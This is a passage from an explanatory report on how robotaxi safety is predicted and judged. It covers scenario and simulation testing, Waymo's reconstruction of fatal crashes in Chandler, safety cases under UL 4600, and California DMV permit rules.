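Scenario testing puts the car through a list of situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, on a track or in a simulator. Before testing on California's public roads, companies must test their cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain as closely as practicable. The company itself then decides whether public testing is safe.

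To turn the results into a forecast, an analyst multiplies how often the car meets each scenario per mile by its chance of failing in that scenario, then adds up the products. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 10,000 miles and enters one in every 1,000 of them. It will enter a closed lane once every 10 million miles. In a city with five times as many roadworks, the forecast rises to once every 2 million miles, an adjustment an analyst can't make to a pooled crash rate.

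The main weakness of a forecast based on a list of tests is that it leaves out any hazard nobody listed, however often that hazard occurs on real roads. The people who write the tests may also share the assumptions of the people who wrote the software. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so tests written by the same team might well have left them out too.

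Simulating more miles does not expose failures in conditions the simulator leaves out. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million, according to Zhao and colleagues. Repeating an encounter with slightly different speeds and distances is a good way to find the point at which a car fails. But if the simulator does not include standing water, even 10 billion simulated miles will not show what the car does in a flood.

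Scenarios built from real events depend less on engineers' imagination, but they cover only what has already happened. Koopman's argument about rare hazards implies that much of the remaining risk may lie in events that have not yet happened.

### Waymo's re-run of fatal crashes in Chandler

In 2021, Waymo's researchers published a study of fatal crashes involving human drivers from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where the company's cars drove. They reconstructed 72 crashes and simulated them with a Waymo in place of one of the drivers. In 52 runs, the Waymo replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In the 39 runs where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The outcome did not change in the remaining 8%, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

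The perfect score in the first role is less impressive than it looks, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start many fatal crashes. The second role is a harder test, but its results depend on how accurately the researchers reconstructed each crash. Waymo also ran the simulations of its own software.

Simulations had suggested that Waymo's cars would rarely cause a serious crash but would struggle to avoid being hit from behind. The company's later driving record shows the same pattern, with a very large reduction in injury crashes at intersections and a much smaller one in front-to-rear crashes. This is some evidence for the method, although anyone might have guessed the pattern, and the simulation study did not forecast a crash rate that could be checked against later data.

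The study could not have been used to predict the recalls that followed, because it tested only whether Waymo's software would avoid crashes that human drivers had been in. It could not identify crashes that the software would cause but a human driver would avoid. For example, few human drivers forget a police officer's order because a truck has passed in front of the officer, or drag a pedestrian while pulling over.

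### Mileage as one part of a safety case

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a single argument. Bloomfield and colleagues divide it into claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports them. A company's main claim might be that its cars are acceptably safe in San Antonio. That is too vague to test, so the company would break it into smaller claims, such as that the cars stop before deep water. Track tests could support that claim, while millions of miles on dry roads would support a different one about ordinary collisions.

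A safety case, unlike a crash rate, can include reasons why its claims might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues call these "defeaters" and want the company to look for them. Some defeaters undercut the evidence for a claim, such as the fact that hardly any of the miles in the San Antonio example involved floods. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as the car that got stranded in floodwater there in early April 2026. The company can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe, to find hazards it has not dealt with.

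Waymo's published criteria for approving a new software release similarly combine predicted collision risk with collision-avoidance tests, hazard analysis, compliance with traffic law and monitoring of the cars already in service. Mileage contributes to several of these, but a good mileage record alone would not be enough for approval.

Waymo's approval process has had mixed results. The company's injury-crash rate has stayed low through many releases, which suggests that the process is good at keeping out software that crashes often. But the August 2025 release that made cars pass stopped school buses presumably went through the process too, as did the software recalled over floods, closed lanes and police directions. The process seems to have been weak at catching failures in rare situations, as was the mileage record it was meant to supplement.

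Koopman, the main author of the first edition of the safety-case standard UL 4600, wants safety cases that events can prove wrong. He proposes attaching a measurement and a limit to each important claim. If a company claims that its cars enter closed lanes no more than once in 10,000 encounters, it must count both the entries and the encounters. If the rate exceeds the limit, the claim is false and the company must find out why, even if nobody was hurt. Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 might have triggered such a review, depending on how many closures the cars had encountered.

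Zhao and colleagues' method also shows why a safety case needs a track record. Strong prior confidence in a car greatly reduces the test miles it needs, so the basis for that confidence matters. They suggest looking at how many similar systems that had passed similar checks proved free of safety faults in long use. To justify 90% prior confidence from this history alone, at 95% statistical confidence, 29 comparable programmes would all need to have proved free of safety faults. By June 2026, only three companies had received a permit for driverless deployment in California.

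### Who writes the case and who judges it

California requires a description of the safety case, which must cover 14 areas, including testing, remote assistance and the car's behaviour after a crash. The DMV does not require all the supporting evidence, because it may be long and highly technical, but it wants companies to explain how the evidence supports their claims. Companies can choose among recognised engineering methods because no single safety standard covers automated driving.

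The department also dropped some requirements after companies objected. Its draft would have required a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change. Companies now supply a description when they apply for a permit or when the DMV asks for one. A software update is not among the seven changes that require a modified permit for driverless testing, so a release with a fault like the school-bus one could reach a driverless test fleet without a new description. The DMV also removed a requirement to state how many people would retrieve stranded cars and how quickly, because these details vary. Those details would help in judging whether a company could cope with a city-wide power cut.

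One criticism of safety cases is that companies write their own and choose the evidence. A company that has missed a hazard will probably omit it from its safety case, and one under pressure to launch has a reason to judge its own evidence generously. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt about a safety case.

The argument for having companies write their own safety cases is that only they know their systems well enough, and outsiders can still review the result. The DMV can reject an application, demand more information and consult outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. This is an improvement on the federal approach, in which companies may publish voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on. According to Inside Global Tech, those self-assessments have tended to be high-level descriptions.

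But a reviewer with only a description can find gaps in the reasoning more easily than errors in the data. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" a car must not pose. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same case passes. Companies can also redact confidential material, which makes it harder for independent researchers to compare the claims with what happened later.

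### The missing test against outcomes

No independent evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have properly tested any of these methods on robotaxis. A proper test would compare a forecast made before a launch, based on near misses, simulation or a safety case, with how the cars then performed. Waymo's crash rates have had something close to this test, since outsiders can compare its early figures with its later ones and its results in one city with those in the next.

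The alternatives may still predict safety well, although this has not been tested. They should be able to show how the car behaves when it meets a particular hazard, which is what matters in unfamiliar conditions and which an overall crash rate mostly does not show. Nobody outside the companies has published the results needed to confirm this.

California's new reports could eventually provide a partial test. If the DMV publishes the data in enough detail, researchers could check whether fleets with more hard braking or immobilisations in one period have more crashes in the next. Collecting enough crashes would take a long time. Permit holders drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and at Waymo's injury-crash rate that distance would produce only about six injury crashes across all the companies.
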